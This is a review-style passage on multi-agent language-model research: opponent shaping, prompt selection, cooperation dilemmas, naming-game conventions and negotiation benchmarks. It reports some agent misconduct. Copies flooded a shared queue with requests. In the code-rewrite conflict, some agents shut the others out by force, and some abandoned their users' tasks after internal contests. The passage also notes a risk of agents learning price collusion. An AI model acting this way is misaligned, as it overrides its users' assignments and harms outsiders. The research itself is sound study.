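For example, suppose cooperating hurts the agent ($A^1_t = -1$) but helps its partner ($A^2_t = 3$). Piche and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$ for the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agent's only earlier advantage was 2 in the previous round, the extra term is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 3 \times (0.9 \times 2) = 2.43$. The total is 1.43, so cooperation becomes more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −3.43 and cooperation becomes less likely. Ordinary training would use −1 in both cases.

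If the strength $\beta$ is too small, agents learn greedy play as before, but if it is too large, they can increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, since the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues therefore chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greedy play.

They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with this method in eight runs per game, then paired the resulting agents with cooperators and defectors. In Split No-Comm, these partners followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the defectors came from ordinary training and the cooperators from training on the sum of both agents' rewards. The table shows average payoffs per round.

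| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

Two cooperators in Trust-and-Split earned 49.9 each, close to the maximum of 50, but cooperators lost heavily to defectors. Advantage Alignment agents earned somewhat less with each other than two cooperators did, but much more than two defectors would, and they lost little when they met a defector. They also took advantage of cooperators, who never retaliate. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate because it could not earn more by defecting.

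The method doesn't always work. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. All three attempts to train another model, Olmo 3 7B, on Trust-and-Split also failed because its outputs became malformed. Duque and colleagues also proved that Advantage Alignment leaves any Nash equilibrium unchanged, including permanent mutual defection. The method can therefore steer agents away from defection during training, but it cannot change a pair that already always defects.

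Advantage Alignment also needs the other agent's rewards during training, to compute that agent's advantages. A developer who trains a model against itself has these rewards, but a company training its purchasing agent on real negotiations with another company's agent usually does not. With more than two agents, the version in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) needs this information for every other agent, because it sums the extra term over all of them. The agent no longer needs this information after training.

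Two recent methods avoid this requirement, though only in small games and with much simpler agents than language models. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to act as the update rule. Developing the network requires information about opponents, but once developed, it updates an agent using only that agent's own experience and payoff table. The learned rule had the best average score in a tournament against established methods.

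Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used ordinary reinforcement learning but changed the training partners. Their agents played half their games against another learner and half against randomly generated fixed strategies, without knowing which kind of partner they had. These agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that trained only with another learner, or that knew who their partner was, ended in mutual defection.

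Weis and colleagues argue that an agent that meets many kinds of partner learns to work out each one's strategy and adapt during the game. This makes the agent exploitable, because a partner can pressure it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents try to exploit each other this way, they push each other towards cooperation.

Variety among partners therefore seems to matter, but not every kind is enough. Piche and colleagues' agents played half their games against older versions of themselves, and without the extra term they still became greedy. Those older versions probably differed much less from each other than random strategies do.

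All these methods define success by what the agents earn. If the two agents are sellers and cooperation means keeping prices high, Advantage Alignment would teach them to punish price cuts. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, try to prevent this by subtracting penalties for harmful coordination, harm to outsiders and exploitability from the training reward. The developer has to specify what counts as harm to outsiders in each game.

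### Selection among copied prompts

Self-interested behaviour can also spread through selection among prompts, without any change to the weights. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed how strong this selection can be, even when agents don't know about it. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, and none had any memory or knew how it was paid. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt.

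Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market where agents paid a fine for wrong answers. It fell from 37% to 10% in a market where they paid for every token of output but not for mistakes, because prompts that led to shorter answers also led to worse ones. The agents that survived in the second market suited its payment rule, but they would have been nearly useless to customers who needed correct answers.

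Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced agents at random. Average accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant over ten runs. Still, the rise suggests that a model may steadily change a population's behaviour by rewriting prompts, even without selection.

### When users copy the most successful agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, applied selection to social dilemmas. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies in plain language, then had the same model turn each strategy into code. Half the prompts asked for a selfish attitude and half for a collective one, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial". Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each game. Because the strategies ran as code, Willis and colleagues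 could simulate large groups without querying a model in every round, and a developer could inspect such strategies before using them.

The simulated population has 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation, their agents play 20-round games in random groups of 4 or 64. They see how many others cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones, and cannot communicate. Each user then compares its average payoff $\pi_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with that of a random other user $j$, and copies $j$'s model and attitude with probability

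$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}.$$

In the main experiment, where the selection strength $s$ is 1, a user copies an equally successful peer 50% of the time, a peer that did better by 0.1 52.5% of the time, and a peer with the largest possible lead 73% of the time. Most copying is therefore close to random, but small advantages add up over 2,000 generations. Users copy only a peer's model and attitude, so a user who switches gets a new strategy from the set for that model and attitude. Occasionally, a user's model or attitude changes at random.

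One of the games is a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. A cooperator gives up 1 point and gets back $2/n$ points from that contribution, where $n$ is the group size, so it would gain $1 - 2/n$ points per round by defecting.

| Group size | Gain from defecting | Loss to each other member |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

In the larger group, the temptation to withhold a contribution nearly doubles, while the harm that doing so can cause another member falls to a sixteenth of what it was. A single member's threat to stop cooperating therefore has almost no effect.

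In the second game, at least half the group must cooperate to prevent a disaster. Everyone gets 2 points if the group succeeds, and each defector keeps an extra point whether or not it does. In the third game, the agents harvest a resource that regrows, and defectors take twice as much as cooperators. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

| | Public good | Disaster prevention | Shared resource |
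|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

In groups of 64, selfish users took over in all three games and welfare was low. It was 0.04 in the public good game and 0.23 in disaster prevention, where universal defection would score 0.24. The worst possible total in disaster prevention occurs when the group falls one cooperator short, because the cooperators then contribute without preventing the disaster.

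Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation survived better in small groups because some consist entirely of collective agents. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective, but almost no groups of 64 will be. Entirely collective groups can earn enough to make their members worth copying.

Retaliation can strengthen this effect. Suppose all four members of a group cooperate in the first round and then continue only if everyone else cooperated in the previous round, which is roughly how Gemini's collective strategies play the public goods game. Each earns 2 points per round. An agent that took one member's place and always defected would earn 2.5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average of 1.08. In a group of 64, the same rule would end cooperation as soon as one agent defected, but a rule that tolerates a few defectors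 would let each defector earn nearly 3 points per round.

Selfish prompts did not always lead to bad outcomes. When Willis and colleagues raised the selection strength from 1 to 4, the share of collective users in the small-group resource game fell from 56% to 12%, yet welfare efficiency rose from 0.91 to 0.94. Most users had switched to Gemini's selfish strategies, which preserve the resource fairly well in groups of 4. The share of selfish prompts can therefore be a misleading measure of welfare.

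With weaker selection ($s = 0.25$), welfare efficiency in the large-group public goods game was 0.19 instead of 0.04, but large groups still did much worse than small ones. The simulation assumes that users know each other's payoffs and can switch freely, so it shows what outcome imitation would lead to but not how quickly real users would reach it.

### Why cooperation lasted in another population

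*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* found that cooperation can survive selection. In its experiment, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on various networks. Their strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi that were copied and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every language and network, although the Hindi populations drifted towards defection.

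One likely reason for the difference is that punishing one defector in a public goods game hurts the whole group, a problem that doesn't arise with only two players.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) provides evidence for this explanation. The study also turned written strategies into code, but used the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. With strategies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, cooperative agents averaged 2.98 points against each other, while aggressive agents averaged 1.00 against each other. When the two types met, both averaged 1.89, so aggression had no advantage.

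Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated selection among 12 agents, starting with four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and each run continued until one attitude had taken over. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, aggression won in 2% to 27% of runs, less than the 33% expected by chance. The models were of about the same generation as those of Willis and colleagues, so newer models alone are unlikely to explain the low welfare in large groups. But when each action had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggression won more often in all 12 combinations, in 14% to 40% of runs.

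The network may also have helped sustain cooperation. Agents with fixed neighbours can form clusters in which cooperators mostly meet each other, whereas Willis and colleagues reshuffle their groups at random. Among the GPT-4o agents, cooperation was highest in scale-free networks, where a few agents have many connections. It fluctuated sharply when every agent was connected to every other, or when all connections ran through one central agent. But it persisted even in those networks, so clustering can't be the whole explanation.

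Results from other studies differ on which networks help cooperation. *NetworkGames* (2025) found more cooperation in regular networks, where everyone has the same number of connections, than in scale-free ones. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) found that fixed connections didn't help GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cooperate the way they help people.

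The evidence for group size is stronger because Willis and colleagues varied it while keeping the strategies and copying rule the same. The GPT-4o population had 50 agents, but they interacted in pairs, so a larger population alone would not have created the same temptation to defect.

The way strategies change could also matter. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, random changes are equally likely to make a user collective or selfish. The GPT-4o strategies were prompts that mutated from one generation to the next, so the mutations themselves may have favoured cooperation, much as rewriting may have raised accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' control. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), however, GPT-4o populations playing a game about donating to others moved to mutual defection within ten generations. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that this experiment had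 no control for biased mutation either, so selection may not have caused the decline.

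## Coordination among similar agents and the formation of conventions

Selection can fill a population with near-identical agents, but many systems start with them because the developer runs several copies of one model. Copies that receive similar text tend to make similar choices. This helps when they need to do the same thing, such as use one file format, but causes problems when they need to work on separate files or otherwise act differently.

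### Matching and spreading out

Suppose $N$ agents each pick one of $K$ targets at the same moment, without communicating. Copies with the same prompt all pick from the same probability distribution. They can match every time if that distribution puts all its weight on one target. But Yuan and colleagues show that the probability of all the agents picking different targets is at most

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right),$$

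which they reach by choosing uniformly at random. This is 50% for two agents and two targets, and only 9% for four agents and four targets.

Reasoning about the other agent doesn't remove the limit if both agents reason alike. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tasks, two agents had to collect eight balls, and neither got a ball when both reached for the same one. With no randomness in the models' outputs, the agents never finished, even when the prompts named one Leader and the other Follower. More randomness led them to choose different balls on some steps, but it made them worse at a second task, in which both had to pick the same ball. Agents that tried to predict their partner's choice were right more than 90% of the time when they had to pick the same ball, but only about 30% of the time when they had to pick different ones.

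Copies of some models can take different roles if they have a way to distinguish themselves. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models in one-round games and told each agent that its counterpart ran the same model. A score of 0 means the agents did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 is the best possible total and −1 the worst. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored between 0.86 and 1.00 both when the agents had to match and when they had to differ. Several small open-weight models did well at matching but scored below −0.5 when they had to differ. In the simplest game that requires agents to differ, copies that choose from the same distribution can't score above 0, so the GPT agents probably used their labels, Player 1 and Player 2, to divide the roles.

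Repeated interaction gives agents more chances to choose different actions, but they don't always do so. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three or four agents decide in each round whether to draw on a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Demand exceeded capacity in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones, although other differences between the runs may have contributed. If each agent drew at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents, demand would exceed capacity in 26% of rounds with three agents and a capacity of one, and 31% with four agents and a capacity of two.

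The payoffs explain part of the difference from the random rule, because an agent that stays away scores a point whenever the others overload the resource. In the symmetric equilibrium with three agents and one place, each agent draws half the time, and overloads occur in 50% of rounds. With four agents and two places, overloads occur in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did roughly as badly as self-interested play would predict, and the larger ones did worse.

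### Shared habits in larger groups

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar problems in more realistic work. In one experiment, 30 copies of a model started building a computer game at the same time. Each could create a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) and give it any name. Eighteen chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded the system with programs that sent requests 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. An agent can get ahead of the others by sending requests more often, but it loses that advantage once they all do the same.

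Agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also settled on the same strategy. They defected at the same time, even though they could communicate, and their rewards fell sharply. An agent that defects to exploit a cooperative partner overlooks that the partner is a copy of itself and is probably making the same calculation.

The same reasoning can support cooperation if the agents know they are copies. In Sinishaw and colleagues' one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection scores 0, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60, and most of the open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. But Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas. The results may differ partly because Sinishaw and colleagues told the agents that they faced the same model.

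Agents can also avoid clashes by hardly working together. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted and few reached the shared version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still had a high acceptance rate. Keeping to separate files is stable and better than constant conflict, but it gives up much of the benefit of collaboration.

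### How a naming game produces a convention

A *convention* is a choice that the members of a group share because each expects the others to make it, although another choice could have served as well. Researchers study how conventions form with the *naming game*. In the version used by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 24 copies of one model play as follows:

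1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The program adds the two choices and the result to each agent's memory, which holds its last five interactions.
5. The program picks a new pair.

The prompt doesn't tell agents that they belong to a population, and nothing rewards them for agreeing across the group. Even so, groups running each of the four models settled on a single letter, and all but those running the oldest model did so within 15 rounds of play across the population. Agents also reached agreement in groups of 200 and with 26 letters to choose from.

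A version with only two names, Q and M, shows how one of them spreads. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the successful name 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to its partner's name 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. If agents always followed this rule and considered only their latest interaction, no convention would form, because a mismatched pair would swap names and the number of agents using each name would stay the same.

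An agent's earlier interactions affect whether it repeats its choice after a mismatch. Agents that had played M in a mismatch, their only interaction so far, chose M again 0.5% of the time. Those that also had an earlier match on M in memory did so 16% of the time. As more agents use M, such matches become more common, and more agents stick with M. For Q, an earlier match had a much smaller effect, raising the rate of repetition from 4.9% to 6.4%. Partly because of such differences, agents that had no clear preference at first were choosing M 56% of the time by their third interaction. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a *collective bias* because testing one agent with an empty memory would not reveal it.

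Once every agent's memory contains only one name, the group normally keeps it. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this stability by adding agents that always used the other name. The share of these agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was in place. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without any added agents, so not every convention is stable.

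### Were the models repeating what they had read?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known result. They also argued that agreement is trivial when agents keep using the most recent name that matched. When they showed models the prompt, the models identified the game as a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice and predicted rapid convergence.

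Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models had described a two-player game. In a larger group, they argued, pairs that kept the first name they matched on would end up with different names from other pairs and block wider agreement. They added that recognising the game cannot explain why initially neutral agents end up favouring particular names, or why a committed minority can overturn an established name.

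The reply is convincing about which name wins, since knowing how naming games usually end gives no reason to prefer M to Q. But the models may still have learned their local rule from text about such games. The rule's origin matters little for lock-in among agents that follow it, but agents might follow a different rule in a situation that looks less like a textbook game.

### Population size and chance

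Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied much larger groups. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word in every state, then had simulated agents draw their choices from these probabilities.

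In small groups, either word can win. As the group grows, one word wins more often, and above a certain size it wins every run that reaches agreement. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs as group size increased. Across the four models and 11 word pairs, the threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000. The winner isn't always the word a single agent prefers. Individual Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The word pairs come from a benchmark of social stereotypes, so which word wins could matter to people outside the group, even though the agents score the same either way.

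*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) points out that the losing word can still be a stable convention in a large group. A group that already used it would keep it, but groups that start with empty memories never settle on it. A developer could therefore see one convention when testing a system with ten agents and the other when running it with 10,000.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, offers a simple model of why size matters. A speaker draws a name from its own probabilities, and the listener moves its probabilities a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what it heard. Suppose there are two names, each message contains $m$ of them, and a small bias $h$ multiplies the odds of saying the first name by $e^h$. In a group of $N$ agents, the first name wins with probability of about

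$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-mNh/\alpha}}.$$

If each message contains one name, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $h = 0.01$, which raises the odds by about 1%, this probability is 54% for 8 agents, 88% for 100 and almost 100% for 800. The outcome depends mostly on chance in a small group, where each message has a large effect, but chance averages out as the group grows and the bias then determines the outcome. GPT-4o agents naming an object "Dog" or "Cat" showed this pattern, with mixed results in groups of 8 and "Cat" winning consistently in groups of 800. These agents were not rewarded for agreeing, and neither name was correct, so agreement alone is not evidence that agents have pooled their knowledge.

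### Memory and networks

In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) instead placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on fixed networks in which each agent had three neighbours. They compared decentralised networks, where short paths connect all the agents, with centralised ones, where agents form clusters or depend on a few bridges. The payoffs were the same as in the original naming game, and the agents remembered two, five or ten interactions.

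Longer memories made coordination worse. In the decentralised networks, pairs matched 99.6% of the time near the end of a run with a memory of two interactions, but 85.2% of the time with a memory of ten. In the centralised networks, the rate fell from 94.2% to 89.1%. Agents with long memories kept old and conflicting evidence, and different names survived in different neighbourhoods. The agents that connected neighbourhoods matched least often. A fall from 99.6% to 85.2% lowers the average payoff from 99 points per interaction to 78, so a divided group earns less even when all the names are equally good.

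With a memory of ten, the centralised networks stabilised faster than the decentralised ones, after an average of 190 interactions compared with 615, but they kept more competing names. Each run stopped after 1,600 interactions, so some of the remaining divisions might have disappeared in longer runs.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) ran the recorded choice tables on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Agreement took up to 12 times as long when each agent had only four neighbours as when any two agents could meet. The same word won most runs on every network in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. The clearest exception was GPT-4o choosing between "tall" and "short", where "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs when any two agents could meet and "short" won at least 94.5%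 when each agent had four neighbours.

The network had a larger effect on how easily a minority could overturn an established convention. In networks where a few agents had many connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention was 3% when they held the most connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least connected positions.

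### When one convention pays more

Apart from such divisions, lock-in in naming games does not reduce what agents earn, because the names on offer are usually equally good. It could do so if one name earned more than the other. Suppose a match on A still earns 100 points, a match on B earns 150, and a mismatch loses 50. If a share $x$ of the group uses B, an agent can expect $200x - 50$ points from B and $100 - 150x$ from A. B is the better choice only if $x$ exceeds about 43%, compared with 50% if both names earned the same. A group that had settled on A would therefore be almost as hard to move as before, although everyone would earn 50% more with B.

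The better option can be much riskier than this. In a game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), two agents each earn 0.55 if both make a costly query and 0.35 if both work locally, but an agent that queries alone earns −0.10. Querying is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 90% likely to query too, so working locally is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Knowing that the partner is a copy can help agents choose the better option. In the one-round stag hunts of Sinishaw and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, and two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9. But these one-round results do not show that a group could escape a bad convention once it had formed. The GPT-5.2 groups in the Weakest Link game, for example, stayed at low effort.

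Groups can also settle on a worse option because they fail to share what they know. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but facts known to only one agent showed that the other was better. After a discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose the better option.

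### Taking turns

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to match but prefer different options. Suppose a match on A gives the first player 3 points and the second 2, a match on B gives them 2 and 3, and a mismatch gives both nothing. Always playing A is efficient but unequal. Alternating between A and B is just as efficient and gives each player an average of 2.5, and people often alternate when they play repeatedly.

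Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even when its partner alternated. With the payoffs above, that would give GPT-4 an average of 1.5 and its partner 1, while following the partner's lead would give both 2.5. This pattern isn't an equilibrium, since GPT-4 could have earned more by changing its own behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as a gap between understanding an opponent and acting on that understanding.

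Later results vary widely by model. In the repeated games of *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents coordinated almost perfectly, GPT-4o agents coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B agents remained largely uncoordinated. Agents that match every time aren't necessarily taking turns, because they may always be playing the option one of them prefers. Communication doesn't reliably help. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Llama 4 agents playing in English or Arabic often did slightly better without messages.

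In Sinishaw and colleagues' one-round version, where taking turns is impossible, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60, well below its scores in the stag hunt and pure matching games. Gemma 4 e4B, a small open-weight model, scored −0.88, which means its copies failed to match in nearly every game.

Agents doing practical work can face a similar conflict. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Only one version could be in use, so they could not all succeed. Each model went through 120 episodes of up to four hours, which could end in four ways:

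- **Truce:** all three agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Force:** one agent shut the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Some Mythos episodes were first settled by force and reached a truce only later, so greater capability didn't always lead directly to cooperation.

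A truce also isn't necessarily good for the people who assigned the tasks. In many of the truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which left the decision to someone with the authority to make it. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a performance contest between the three versions, and the two losing agents abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

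## Bargaining and repeated negotiation

Agents can negotiate several terms at once, such as price, quantity and delivery date, and either side can walk away. They may fail to agree, or agree only after a harmful delay. They may also settle on terms when other terms would have suited both better. This last loss is the hardest to notice because both sides still gain from the deal.

### Surplus, the frontier and the cost of delay

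A party's *surplus* is what it gains from a deal compared with having no deal. If a machine costs a seller 43 to make and is worth 63 to a buyer, a sale creates a total surplus of 20, and the price determines only how they divide it.

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of Pareto-efficient deals, where neither side can gain unless the other loses. When price is the only term, every price between 43 and 63 is on the frontier. Deals with several terms can lie below the frontier.

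Suppose a buyer and a seller have to divide two issues, each in any proportion. The buyer values the first issue at 8 and the second at 2, while the seller values them at 2 and 8. Both get nothing if they don't agree.

| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split each issue evenly | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Buyer takes the first issue, seller the second | 8 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
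| Buyer takes both | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

As in the Trust-and-Split game, the gain comes from giving each item to whoever values it more. The second and third deals are on the frontier, although the third leaves the seller with nothing. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the deal with the largest product of the two surpluses. Here, it is the trade that gives each side 8.

Delay can cancel this gain. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round of talks, the trade is still worth more than an immediate even split if it takes four extra rounds ($16 \times 0.9^4 = 10.5$), but not five. With a discount factor of 0.4, one extra round makes the trade worth less than the immediate split.

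Even splits can become a habit because every deal looks fair. Each side gains 5 points every time, and the payoff record doesn't show the 6 points they missed. Revealing one's priorities is also risky. A seller who knows how much the buyer wants the first issue could demand all of the second and 37.5% of the first, leaving the buyer with the same 5 points. But if both sides knew each other's values, either would gain by proposing the trade, and the other by accepting it. The habit therefore lasts only while the parties don't know each other's priorities or don't act on them.

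A single even split loses the parties 6 points they could have gained. If the same parties keep repeating it, it becomes a stable sub-optimal outcome. Over 20 deals they lose 120 points, so they could use the first few deals to find out what the other side wants and still come out ahead.

### How good single deals are

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how close agents come to the frontier. Its benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals, with one or more buyers, sellers and products. A contract sets a price and other terms, such as the length of a lease, and the agents don't know how much the other side values each term. Each of five models played both buyer and seller, for up to 20 rounds per task.

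Only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model, but the average agreement captured just 57% to 67% of the maximum joint surplus. The even split in the two-issue example captures 62.5%. A deal counts as on the frontier if it comes within 5 percentage points of the maximum. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the frontier most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. For every model, at most 8.9% of agreements were both close to the frontier and fairly even.

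Some deals left one side worse off than no deal would have. When Liu, Gu and colleagues scored these deals and failed negotiations as zero, the average joint surplus fell to between 29% and 54% of the maximum. Timeouts were too rare to explain a drop that large, so many negotiations probably ended on terms that one side should have refused.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), agents reached much better deals in a simpler setting. A buyer and a seller have ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The prompts give both agents the payoff formulas and both sides' discount factors. The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side acts optimally given its beliefs and updates them from the other's offers. The table shows results for nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each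 playing against itself. Efficiency is the share of the largest possible surplus that the agents achieve.

| | Agreement | Rounds | Efficiency before delay costs | Efficiency after delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Oldest and weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Equilibrium benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

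The flagship models found better deals than the weakest ones but took longer, so the two groups did about equally well once their payoffs were discounted for delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a party keeps 81% of the value of a surplus it receives in the third round, but with a factor of 0.4 it keeps only 16%. Agents exchange offers within seconds, so a real firm would rarely lose this much from two extra rounds. Liang and Xu therefore treat the discounted figure as a stress test, not an estimate of actual losses.

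The contrast with AgenticPay probably arises largely because an agent can calculate the best quantity when there are two terms and known formulas, whereas in AgenticPay it had to discover the other side's preferences over several terms. But the models and scoring also differ.

### Knowing the other side's priorities

If hidden preferences were the only obstacle, agents that knew each other's preferences would find the valuable trades. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this by having two agents negotiate a car sale with ten contract terms, including price, delivery time, model, color and warranty. In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, with 100 negotiations per condition. The table shows each side's average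 result on a scale from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal contract).

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller. In terms of the two-issue example, once the seller learned that the buyer cared about the first issue, it conceded more on that issue without asking for more on the second.

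The agents had understood the information. Cosentino and colleagues extracted the beliefs agents stated in their written reasoning and found that informed buyers' beliefs were more than 70% accurate by the middle of the negotiation. But when agents moved an offer towards what they thought the other side wanted, they usually gained little or nothing on their own priorities. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price depended strongly on the first price anyone proposed and only weakly on how much either side cared about price.

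Cosentino and colleagues then had agents follow a template before each offer, naming something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package combining the two. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the average distance from the frontier stayed about the same (0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it). In one negotiation, both sides proposed sensible packages that didn't fit together. Stating a trade each turn apparently isn't enough if the agents don't build on each other's proposals.

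Knowing the priorities reduced the distance from the frontier (from 0.084 to 0.053 without the template), so it helped the pair somewhat, even though it didn't reliably help the agent that had this knowledge.

### What agents learn from earlier deals

These experiments all concern single deals. Parties that meet repeatedly could learn each other's priorities from past offers and correct their mistakes. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents negotiate a sale 20 times, giving them the history of every earlier negotiation. They tried 49 combinations of prompts, such as "cunning" or "fairness valuing". In most combinations, the first agent did about as well in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

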